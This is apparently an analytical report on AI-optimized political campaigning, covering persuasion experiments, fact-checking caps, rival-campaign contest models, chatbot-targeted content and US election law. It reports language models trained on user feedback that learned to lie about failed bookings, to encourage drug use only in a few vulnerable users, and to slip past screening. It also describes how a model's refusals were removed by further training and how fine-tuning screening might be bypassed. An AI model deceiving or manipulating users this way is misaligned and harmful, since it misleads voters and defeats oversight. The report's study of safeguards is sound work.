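A system can behave well on average but badly with a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

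In the result most relevant to campaigns, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with users who described personal problems. They made only 2 percent of the users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognize gameable users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference from the original model.

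All of this happened in simulation, with models that are now old (Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters). However, Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from people. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues from the same period, training on human ratings taught models to convince the raters that wrong answers were right.

A campaign that rewards its software for replies or donations could create the same incentive. If 2 percent of supporters give money whenever a text claims that the candidate is about to go bankrupt, the software will earn more reward by sending them that claim, and it gains nothing by sending it to anyone who would find it annoying.

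Screening the training data helped only partly. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to help, even when they made up three-quarters of it, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

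### Telling the model to be truthful

The easiest restraint to add is a sentence in the model's instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI, which argued either for or against it. Fact-checking rated about 91 percent of the theories false. The table shows how belief changed, on a 100-point scale, from before the conversation to after it.

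| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The standard model's safeguards made almost no difference, since it argued for the conspiracy in 97 percent of cases. Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the effect of promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent of the standard model's.

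The instruction had no clear effect on the arguments against conspiracies. Having to be truthful makes a persuader only slightly less effective when plenty of true evidence supports the case, but much less effective when it doesn't. Most campaign messages fall between these extremes, because a candidate with a real record usually has some true things to boast about. A truthfulness requirement would therefore probably reduce an ordinary campaign's effect by less than two-thirds, with the largest reductions for the campaigns with the weakest facts.

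However, Costello and colleagues only instructed the model and didn't train it for persuasion afterward. El and Zou also instructed their models to stay faithful, but training still changed what the models wrote. A reward that ignores accuracy can teach a model to follow such an instruction less closely, so a campaign that keeps optimizing would also have to keep measuring accuracy.

### Misleading with true statements

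Even under the accuracy instruction, the AI raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's claims were true in all three versions, even without the instruction. The model picked out suggestive facts, left out context and put true statements side by side so that they implied something false. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model still raised belief by 11.5 points.

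When models are free to lie, they may rarely rely on misleading statements alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders steering people toward a wrong answer made false statements in 51 percent of conversations and misleading ones in 37 percent. But only 1.4 percent of all conversations, including those with human persuaders, contained misleading statements without any false ones. Filtering out false statements could make such conversations more common, because misleading statements would be the best remaining option. Misleading statements would also be hard to filter, because human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they looked for.

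Bayesian persuasion is an economic theory of how much a persuader can gain without lying. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a candidate is a competent manager, and will vote for the candidate if that chance rises to at least 50 percent. The campaign never wins this vote if it reveals nothing, and wins it 30 percent of the time if it reveals the whole truth.

The campaign could instead commission a review that passes every competent manager and three in seven incompetent ones, and publish the result whatever it is. The candidate then passes with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60 percent. Half of those passes belong to competent managers, so a pass raises the voter's estimate to exactly 50 percent and wins the vote. The campaign wins twice as often as it would by revealing everything, even though nobody lies and the voter understands how lenient the review is.

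Models can learn to choose what to reveal in this way. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it when a second model moved toward its position. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to other listeners. All of the listeners were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well this skill works on voters.

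### Checking messages before they go out

Approved source material limits what a chatbot draws on, and El and Zou's results give a rough idea of how well that works. El and Zou gave their models a biography and told them to stick to it. GPT-4o flagged added numbers in 5 to 6 percent of the models' statements before training and 6 to 7 percent after. Newer and larger models would probably do better.

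Software can also check each reply for false claims before the agent sends it. Suppose 16 out of every 100 claims are false, and the checker catches 80 percent of those while wrongly blocking 10 percent of the true ones. It would block about 13 false claims and 8 true ones, and about 4 percent of the remaining claims would be false.

Checking drafts for accuracy might reduce persuasion only slightly, particularly for a system that already drafts 12 replies. If the checker rejected half the drafts, the software would send the best of the remaining 6, and the multiplier in the selection formula would fall from 1.63 to 1.27. That would remove about 22 percent of the reward model's benefit, or half a point of the 2.3 points that the open Llama models gained. The estimate assumes that false drafts are no more persuasive than accurate ones, as the evidence mostly suggests. Checking would also delay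 each reply, but voters don't expect instant answers to their texts.

Staff may be able to approve every reply, even at this scale, because so few voters answer campaign texts. The Wisconsin campaign received about 10,000 replies. If each led to a conversation with seven messages from the AI, staff would have 70,000 messages to read. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 580 hours, or five people working full time for three weeks. At $20 an hour, it would add about $11,600, raising the earlier estimate of $99 per vote to about $122.

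The greater difficulty is that people who approve thousands of nearly identical messages stop reading them closely. They also see one message at a time, and they can't tell from its text that the software sends it only to people who are easy to frighten.

An auditor can find that kind of pattern in the logs, but only by looking for it. If a system manipulates 2 percent of voters and the auditor reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13 percent chance that none involves a manipulated voter. With 300 conversations the chance falls to about 0.2 percent, but the auditor would still have only about six examples to recognize among hundreds of normal ones. A better method would be to start with the conversations that drew the strongest responses. If the log also kept the unsent drafts and their scores, the auditor could check whether the reward model had given false drafts higher scores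 than accurate ones.

A campaign that finds false claims in its logs could also correct them. After the experiments, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them and rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Participants then believed the conspiracy less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, from researchers they were already talking to, whereas many voters would ignore a campaign's text admitting that last week's was wrong.

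### A cap on false claims

A campaign could also change the reward itself, so that the system maximizes support subject to a limit on falsehood:

maximize S subject to F ≤ c

S is the average gain in support per conversation, F is the average number of false claims, and c is the cap on F. Developers usually turn this cap into a penalty by training the system on S − λF and raising λ until F falls to c.

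To discourage lying, the penalty for a false claim has to exceed the persuasion the claim adds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. If a false claim adds that much and the fact-checker always catches it, any penalty above 0.30 points is enough. If the checker catches only 80 percent of false claims, the penalty has to exceed about 0.38 points. No penalty is large enough to discourage a misleading set of true facts, because the checker never catches it.

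The cap should limit the number of false claims rather than their share. The most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.5 claims, about 7 of them false. A system could cut the false share from 30 percent to 10 by adding 45 trivial true claims, without reducing the number of false claims voters hear.

With a cap, the system is also optimized against the checker. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant shows how this could go wrong, since it learned a behavior that the screening model didn't flag. Testing the system with a different checker from the one used in training would catch some of these cases. Human fact-checkers could also regularly review a sample of messages, especially those with the highest persuasion scores.

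### What AI developers block

Campaigns mostly rent their models from a few companies, which can refuse certain uses. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the same training for sales pitches and social media posts.

Yet the reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is a version of GPT-4o that researchers fine-tuned through the same service, on tens of thousands of political conversations. OpenAI may have made an exception because some of the researchers work for the British government's AI Security Institute. Or its screening may check for campaign speeches but not for models that only score replies. If the screening has that gap, a campaign could get most of what the rule is meant to prevent.

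Blocking fine-tuning also doesn't affect ordinary use, including the texting agents of 2026, which generally run on standard models. Campaigns that want to fine-tune can download an open model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* started from a Llama model that someone else had already altered to refuse less. When told to make texts more persuasive, the model still sometimes answered, "I can't help with this kind of request." Training it on conspiracy websites ended the refusals.

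Developers can instead build restraint into the model. Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false, compared with 41 percent of Claude's, 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. All four models have successors, which may behave differently. The claims in the experiment were also easy for a model to recognize as conspiracy theories, and a model might not show the same resistance to writing a slanted account of an opponent's voting record.

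Some developers also test for manipulation before releasing a model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) expands on tests that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. It uses conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people change their beliefs or decisions, so it can detect manipulation that fails. But a developer can test only the model it releases. If a campaign then uses its own reward model to choose among replies, voters will receive a different selection from the one the developer tested.

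## What happens when rival campaigns optimize against each other

Most persuasion experiments test one side's messages at a time, but in an election both campaigns can buy the same software. Fung and Lessig expected that if one campaign used Clogger, its opponent would respond with a rival machine. Economists have a simple model of such a race, called a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock. In this model, when messages become cheaper, both sides send more of them and neither becomes more likely to win.

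### A contest between two campaigns

Suppose two campaigns send x and y messages, each message costs c, and victory is worth V to either campaign. The first campaign's chance of winning is its share of all the messages, x / (x + y), so its expected gain is:

V × x / (x + y) − c × x

One more message raises its chance of winning by about y / (x + y)². The campaign should keep sending until that increase is worth only what the message costs, which happens when V × y / (x + y)² = c. The same reasoning for the second campaign gives V × x / (x + y)² = c. Both equations can hold only if x and y are equal, and setting y = x gives:

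x = V / (4c)

This is an equilibrium because neither campaign can do better by changing only its own number of messages. If victory is worth $1 million and a message costs 4 cents, each campaign sends 6.25 million messages and spends $250,000. If the cost halves to 2 cents, each sends 12.5 million but still spends $250,000 and has an even chance of winning. Each would be $250,000 better off if neither sent any messages, but then either could win outright by sending just one, so an agreement to send none would be hard to keep.

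In a real election one message doesn't beat silence, because party loyalty and the economy matter too. Suppose messages decide only a share m of the outcome, and the rest is an even chance. The first campaign then wins with probability (1 − m)/2 + m × x / (x + y), and the equilibrium becomes:

x = mV / (4c)

When m is 10 percent and each message costs 4 cents, each campaign sends 625,000 messages. A campaign that sends none still wins 45 percent of the time. Halving the cost per message still doubles the number of messages.

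The model also assumes that the campaigns choose at the same time, have enough money and write equally persuasive messages. If the first campaign's messages become twice as persuasive, its chance of winning rises to two-thirds when messages decide everything, but only to 51.7 percent when m is 10 percent. Both campaigns then send 11 percent fewer messages, because they have less reason to compete in a lopsided race. Once the second campaign buys the same software, the chances of winning are even again and both campaigns send more messages.

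If voters read less from both sides, messages decide less of the outcome, so m falls. If m and the cost both halve, the volume stays the same. Whether cheap AI leads to escalation therefore depends on whether costs fall faster than voters' attention.

AI also lowers only part of the cost. In the earlier estimate for Wisconsin, sending the opening texts accounted for about $44,000 of the $49,000 total, so even if the conversations were free, the number of texts in this model would rise by only about 11 percent. Social media posts cost almost nothing to deliver, so cheaper writing matters much more for them. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Russian-backed site that used AI to publish much more without becoming less persuasive.

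### Copying what works

A campaign can copy a rival's successful messages as well as its software. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) reports that Senate ads from both parties had converged on the same two issues by August 2026. Policing came up in 31 percent of Democratic airings and 36 percent of Republican ones, and immigration in 29 and 38 percent. The campaigns might have copied each other, but they would also converge without seeing each other's ads if they read the same polls.

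Evidence of copying is more direct among agents on the same side. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a propaganda campaign on a platform modeled on X. The University of Southern California, where several of the researchers work, announced the results in March 2026.

All 50 users in the simulation were language models. Ten were operators instructed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users based on real Twitter profiles from the 2020 US election. Half of these ordinary users agreed with the campaign's politics and half didn't. In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw recommended posts and chose whether to post, comment, re-share or follow someone.

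The researchers ran each of three versions three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they received a summary every five rounds of how their posts had done, and each made three recommendations. A separate agent combined these into a plan of five strategies for everyone.

| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
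|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

The operators learned from results without any further training. They repeated messages that had done well and re-shared posts that teammates had boosted, and they recommended the same tactics in their joint plans. Orlando and colleagues emphasize that knowing one's teammates worked almost as well as planning together. But even when operators couldn't identify their teammates, 82 percent of their re-shares went to them, compared with the 18 percent expected if they had picked accounts at random. Much of the coordination seems to have come from having the same goal.

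The rise in hashtag use is less certain than it looks, because the 42 percent figure had a standard deviation of 19 points across runs. The university reports consistent results with 500 agents in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). In the same article, researcher Luca Luceri says such campaigns are "already technically possible", but notes that this was only a simulation.

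The simulation had no rival campaign. A second team of ten operators would have competed for the same 40 users, which might have eliminated some of the additional re-shares. The simulation also didn't measure opinions or votes, and using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it. The copying made the team easier to spot, because operators' posts had a similarity score of about 0.9 out of 1, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users. A platform could therefore look for groups of accounts that post alike.

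### Competing for attention

More messages can reduce the attention each one gets, which gives campaigns a reason to send even more. Suppose a voter reads ten political texts a week, however many arrive. If two campaigns each send ten, the voter reads about five from each. If one campaign doubles to 20, the voter reads about 6.7 of its texts and 3.3 of its rival's. If the rival then doubles too, the voter again reads about five from each but ignores 30 texts a week instead of ten.

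A campaign can also compete for attention by making its messages more startling. PBS News' *Campaigns spend big to sway voters with increasingly personal attack ads* (October 2026) described the attacks in closing ads as "getting more personal and more artificial". That is a reporter's impression, and campaigns often turn harsher near the end even without help from software. A change Facebook made in 2018 provides a better test because it altered how much attention such content could win.

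### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by how much "meaningful" interaction they were likely to produce. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe the point system the company used to measure success. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a re-share without text five, and a significant comment 30. Other multipliers depended on whether the people interacting were friends or strangers.

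Under the basic point values, a party's post about a new clinic that gets 100 likes and two significant comments scores 160. An attack on an opponent that gets 40 likes and 20 significant comments scores 640, four times as much, even if most of the comments are complaints.

European parties told Facebook researchers that they had adapted to the change. In an April 2019 report, the researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of it. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

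But politicians had reasons to blame Facebook for their own tone. A Washington Post investigation, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), compared the Polish claims with data from Sotrender, a social media analytics firm. Negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of Poland's two main parties, appeared to turn negative in 2015, after losing elections and before the 2018 change. Its main rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The data covered only official pages, and parties could have moved their attacks to unofficial ones.

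Other research supports the claim that Facebook rewarded divisive content. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw used American Facebook data from 2017 to 2019 and found that engagement with less reliable news rose relative to reliable news at the time of the 2018 change. Engagement with divisive articles rose too, but Shaw treats this result more cautiously because he estimated divisiveness with a language-processing model. *Keep them engaged!* covered 9,703 posts by 68 parties in 12 European countries during the 2019 European elections and found that users engaged more with negative and populist posts. Because it covers only one election, it can't establish whether the 2018 change caused this pattern.

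There is therefore good evidence that Facebook changed what it rewarded, but the evidence that parties became more negative in response is mostly what the parties themselves say. Negative campaigning did become more common in European parties' Facebook posts between 2014 and 2019, but it remained a small share of them, and Facebook's ranking was only one of many things that changed in those years.

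Facebook's later changes can be used to test the claim. Facebook gradually reduced the weight of the angry emoji and set it to zero by October 2020. Its parent company, Meta, announced in February 2021 that it would show users less political content and reversed that policy in January 2025, according to *A Pretty Blunt Approach*. If the ranking had been driving their tone, parties should have become less negative as the reward for anger fell.

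The Polish case also shows that high engagement can bring few votes. The far-right Confederation party had the largest Facebook following of any Polish party, and its social media chief said its emotional messages did well there, but it won only about 7 percent of the vote in 2019. Software rewarded for engagement would still favor that style and could adopt it within days, whereas the Spanish parties' staff said they tried to resist it.

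### When messages change the voters

A campaign's messages can also change the opinions its system learns from. Machine learning researchers call this self-induced distributional shift, meaning that a system's own actions change its future data.

Suppose a message about crime moves voters who care most about crime by 4 points and everyone else by 1, while a message about housing moves everyone by 2.2. If 30 percent of voters care most about crime, the crime message averages 1.9 points and the system should choose housing. But if weeks of crime ads raise that share to 45 percent, the crime message averages about 2.4 points and becomes the better choice. The two messages are equally effective when the share is 40 percent. A system that happens to start with crime ads could push the share past that level, and its later tests would then correctly show that the crime message works better.

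If a campaign has focused on crime, randomized tests don't reveal how that focus changed voters' responses, because everyone in the tests has lived through the same campaign. The tests measure which messages work on voters now, not which would have worked if the campaign had talked about housing. The rival's system learns from the same electorate, so crime messages would test best for it too. Both campaigns would then focus on crime without either copying the other.

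Another concern, from research on influenceable preferences, is that a system that can change what people want may earn more reward by doing so than by serving their existing preferences. A system rewarded only for answers given right after a message earns nothing for changing voters' later priorities, though it may still change them by accident. Rewarding it for support measured weeks later would also reward it for making voters easier to persuade next time.

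No published experiment appears to have followed a campaign's system through this process. Shaw's Facebook study is a partial example from outside campaigning. Facebook's 2018 change showed people more posts from users close to them. Shaw estimates that for each 1 percent rise in the network's like-mindedness, people's tendency to engage with news from their own side rather than the other rose by 0.46 percent. Facebook's ranking relied on engagement, so the change altered the behavior that guided the ranking. But Shaw assumes that people's beliefs stayed fixed and attributes the effect to reputation, arguing that people share partisan news more boldly when they expect approval.

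This loop is probably weak within one campaign. In the study that compared AI with elite debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared five to ten months later, so opinions may drift back before they affect much of the data. The effects could last longer if both sides repeat the same themes from one election to the next.

### Campaigning to the chatbots

Campaigns have also begun to compete over the answers voters get from public chatbots. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes a pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts in 2026. Visigent, a Texas firm, proposed to make chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini present Minogue as the preferred choice on key issues.

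The plan used the same loop as a texting campaign, but with chatbots' answers as the feedback instead of voters' replies. The firm would publish hundreds of policy pages, buy placements on websites that chatbots often cite, and post on Reddit and YouTube. It would then track how the major chatbots answered political questions and revise the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Fees for this kind of work range from hundreds of dollars a month for simple monitoring to tens of thousands for a full service.

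The pitch is evidence that someone is selling the service, but it doesn't show that the service works. Minogue's campaign didn't respond to Reuters, and Visigent wouldn't name its six political clients. Reuters also cites Cameron Hickey, who runs the nonprofit National Conference on Citizenship, as saying that about 25 percent of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. This is compatible with the finding that only about half a percent of American conversations with Claude touched on elections, because a voter who asked even once counts toward the 25 percent.

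Influencing a chatbot can mean just giving it accurate information. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports on CampSight, a tool that the liberal-leaning group Run for Something built to track what chatbots tell voters about candidates. When voters asked about a transit board election in the Denver area, the chatbots seemed to have no information about the race. One candidate responded by getting every candidate in the race, including opponents, a profile on the election reference site Ballotpedia.

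A campaign can probably change a chatbot's answers most in little-known races like that one, where a single page may be most of what the chatbot can find. In a race for governor, both sides can publish hundreds of pages, and the contest model applies again. Each campaign has to keep publishing to hold its share of the material, even if the chatbot's answer ends up about the same.

The pages could also affect later AI systems. Marketplace reports that consultants want candidates to appear in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. A future model trained on those pages might write the next campaign's messages or simulate its voters. If the pages exaggerate how popular a candidate's positions are, the simulated voters might too, though nobody has measured whether this happens.

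### AI ads as a sign of adoption

The growth in spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms shows that campaigns adopted the technology, whether or not the ads won votes. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count. Deck reported a later total of $187 million after the election.

| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending |
|---|---|---|
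| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million |
| After the election | Not reported | $187 million |

The May figures appear in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and its September update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October count. The researchers found ads through news coverage, disclaimers and visual signs of AI, so they missed any that looked ordinary and carried no label. AI ads probably grew as a share of political ad spending, even though all political spending rises toward an election. In May they made up about 1 percent of spending on congressional and governors' races. If $187 million were still only 1 percent of the total,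 political ad spending would be almost $19 billion, far more than the $7 billion or so reported in late October.

The counts show little sign of a large increase in the number of ads. Average spending per ad was roughly $600,000 in May, $490,000 in September and $620,000 in October. Campaigns were putting large sums behind a few hundred ads, much as they do with conventional ones, instead of running thousands of cheap versions. But mass-produced variations would be harder to identify, so the counts could have missed them.

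Democrats also didn't rush to match Republicans. In September, pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 83 percent of spending on identified AI ads and pro-Democratic sponsors for 14 percent, a slightly wider gap than in May. If each side had to copy the other's technology quickly to stay competitive, the gap should have narrowed.

### Why escalation might not happen

Opposing messages may cancel out, but this is one of the weaker reasons to doubt escalation because it mainly limits the messages' effect on who wins. In the contest model, the messages cancel completely, yet both sides still send millions because a side that stopped alone would lose the race.

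A fixed budget also limits volume less than it seems to, because a campaign can send more messages if the price of each one falls. With $100,000, it can send 2.5 million messages at 4 cents each, or 5 million at 2 cents. The price might not fall for texts, because AI doesn't reduce the delivery fee.

Voters' reactions could be a stronger limit. An attack might lower the opponent's support by 3 points and the attacker's by 1, because some voters punish whoever made it. In a two-way race, the attacker still gains 2 points on the opponent. But if a third candidate picks up all 4 points, the attacker may end up further from winning. Attacks can therefore escalate further between two candidates than in a crowded primary or a multiparty election. Voters can also opt out of a campaign's texts, which stops the campaign from texting them about anything else.

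One side may abstain, as Democrats largely did with AI-generated ads. If messages decide only a tenth of the outcome, an abstaining campaign has a 45 percent chance of winning under the earlier formula, which it might accept to avoid a backlash. But a campaign that avoids AI in public can still use it in private. Marketplace cites a summer 2026 survey in which 87 percent of campaigns and strategists used AI, and reports that campaigns are using it more while talking about it less.

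Spending on Senate ads of all kinds is consistent with campaigns both matching their rivals' spending and withdrawing from races. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Republican spending advantage shrank from $113 million in the last two weeks of September to about $70 million in the next two weeks. Later in October, spending fell in North Carolina and Georgia, where pro-Republican groups cut back considerably. Campaigns evidently don't match every increase, and they may leave a race when they think the money would help more elsewhere.

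### Telling escalation from saturation

Campaigns are escalating if they send more messages as costs fall, even though each message has less effect. Saturation occurs when voters give messages so little attention that sending more isn't worthwhile. Reply rates could drop in either case, so observers would have to see whether campaigns then send more messages to tell which is happening.

| Observation | Escalation | Saturation |
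|---|---|---|
| Messages per voter as costs fall | Keep rising | Level off or fall |
| Response to falling reply rates | More messages or harsher ones | Less texting, with money moved elsewhere |
| Response to a rival's increase | A matching increase soon after | Little or none |
| Tone | Harsher where both sides optimize for attention | No harsher there than in similar races |

A campaign's own tests wouldn't show whether its rival's messages cancel out its gains. Suppose its texts gain it 500 votes and its rival's texts win back the same number. A randomized test by either campaign would show that its own texts work, so each would have good reason to continue, even though the two sets of texts together leave the margin unchanged.

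An experiment by Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election, so it measured the combined effect of both sides' ads. A platform could separate cancellation from saturation by randomly assigning users to see both sides' ads, only one side's, only the other's, or neither. If each side's ads work when shown alone but have no effect together, they are canceling each other out. If they have no effect even when shown alone, voters have probably stopped paying attention.

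## What United States law covers

No federal statute limits how many messages rival campaigns send, and none regulates a closed loop as such. The rules that do apply depend on what a message claims or shows, what it discloses, which channel carries it, and whether it interferes with voting. A sentence that is legal in a text message can therefore be illegal in a phone call.

### Impersonation and deepfakes

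Federal law bars a candidate or a candidate's agent from fraudulently claiming to act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. It also bars anyone from making such a claim to raise money. Neither rule covers a campaign that lies about its opponent in its own name.

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces this ban, for a rule applying it to deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments and decided in September 2024 not to write the rule. It instead issued an interpretation, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), under which the ban applies whatever technology someone uses. This guidance doesn't bind campaigns, as The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* points out, and it prohibits nothing new. Public Citizen had itself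 conceded the "narrow reach" of the underlying law.

States have gone further. By July 2026, 31 had laws on political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of a person, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Most allow labeled deepfakes, but Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive ones even with a label. Many of the laws apply only in the 90 days before an election, and Texas's applies only in the last 30. Penalties range from small fines to jail, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

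These laws would rarely apply to a texting agent. California's main deepfake law, for example, covered only "audio or visual media", so it didn't cover a written lie about an opponent. A text in the candidate's own voice isn't a deepfake if the candidate approved it. The laws could apply to an agent that made video ads with an opponent's cloned voice.

### Why courts protect false political claims

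In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices found that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. Governments can still punish lies such as defamation, fraud and perjury, which usually cause a specific harm. Two more justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds and warned that punishing false political speech carries a particular risk of censorship.

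The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and several nearby states, applied this reasoning to campaigns in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). Minnesota had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish false campaign material about a ballot measure. The court struck down the law, partly because opponents could answer false claims themselves. The law also let anyone file a complaint, so campaigns could use it to tie each other up in legal proceedings.

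Both courts demanded strong justification for the laws. Under the strictest test, strict scrutiny, a law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Deepfake laws have mostly failed this test.

California's AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue over it. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the judge accepted that deepfakes can harm elections and that the state has a compelling interest in preventing this. But the law punished only fakes likely to hurt a candidate, not those likely to help one, and California hadn't shown that narrower measures would fail. The judge's examples included banning only false statements about when and where to vote, or letting only candidates who had suffered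 actual harm sue.

The judge also found the law too vague, because the same fake can help a candidate with some voters and hurt them with others. One example was a video of a candidate calling for open borders. A campaign that tests its ads on different groups might know quite precisely which voters the video would repel, but an ordinary person posting it as a joke would not.

A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove such content. The same court blocked it in *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) because of Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

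Hawaii and Montana lost on grounds similar to those in the AB 2839 case. In the Hawaii case, the court ruled that public education and factual replies were less restrictive options (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The Montana case began when a political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photos of candidates on its flyers. Three of the candidates filed complaints, and the committee sued (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). The judge's order allowed the committee to run its general election ads (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

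| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (deepfakes) | Unconstitutional, by an August 2025 ruling whose injunction protects only the people and company that sued |
| California AB 2655 (removal by platforms) | Blocked since August 2025, with the state appealing |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Unconstitutional, by a January 2026 ruling |
| Montana SB 25 | Blocked since September 2026, but only for the committee and its treasurer |
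| Minnesota's deepfake ban | In force, with two lawsuits pending |

In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit declined to block Minnesota's election deepfake law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) explains. One challenger, the video maker Christopher Kohls, labels his videos as parody, so the law doesn't cover them. The other, state representative Mary Franson, had voted for the law and then waited 16 months to sue. The court therefore left the question of whether the law is constitutional to the trial judge.

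That case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by the challengers' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X has had trouble showing that the law threatens it. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota has asked a judge to dismiss X's amended complaint. If either case reaches the main question, the judge will have to follow *281 Care Committee*, which makes the ban look vulnerable. The state's best argument is probably that faking someone's voice is closer to fraud than an ordinary campaign lie is.

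### What a message has to disclose

Federal law requires political committees to state who paid for their public advertising. The Federal Election Commission's rules list broadcast ads, mass mailings, phone banks and paid internet ads, among others, but don't mention text messages. In 2002 the commission exempted some text ads because texts were then limited to 160 characters. It's unclear how far that reasoning applies to today's longer texts, though many campaigns name the sponsor anyway.

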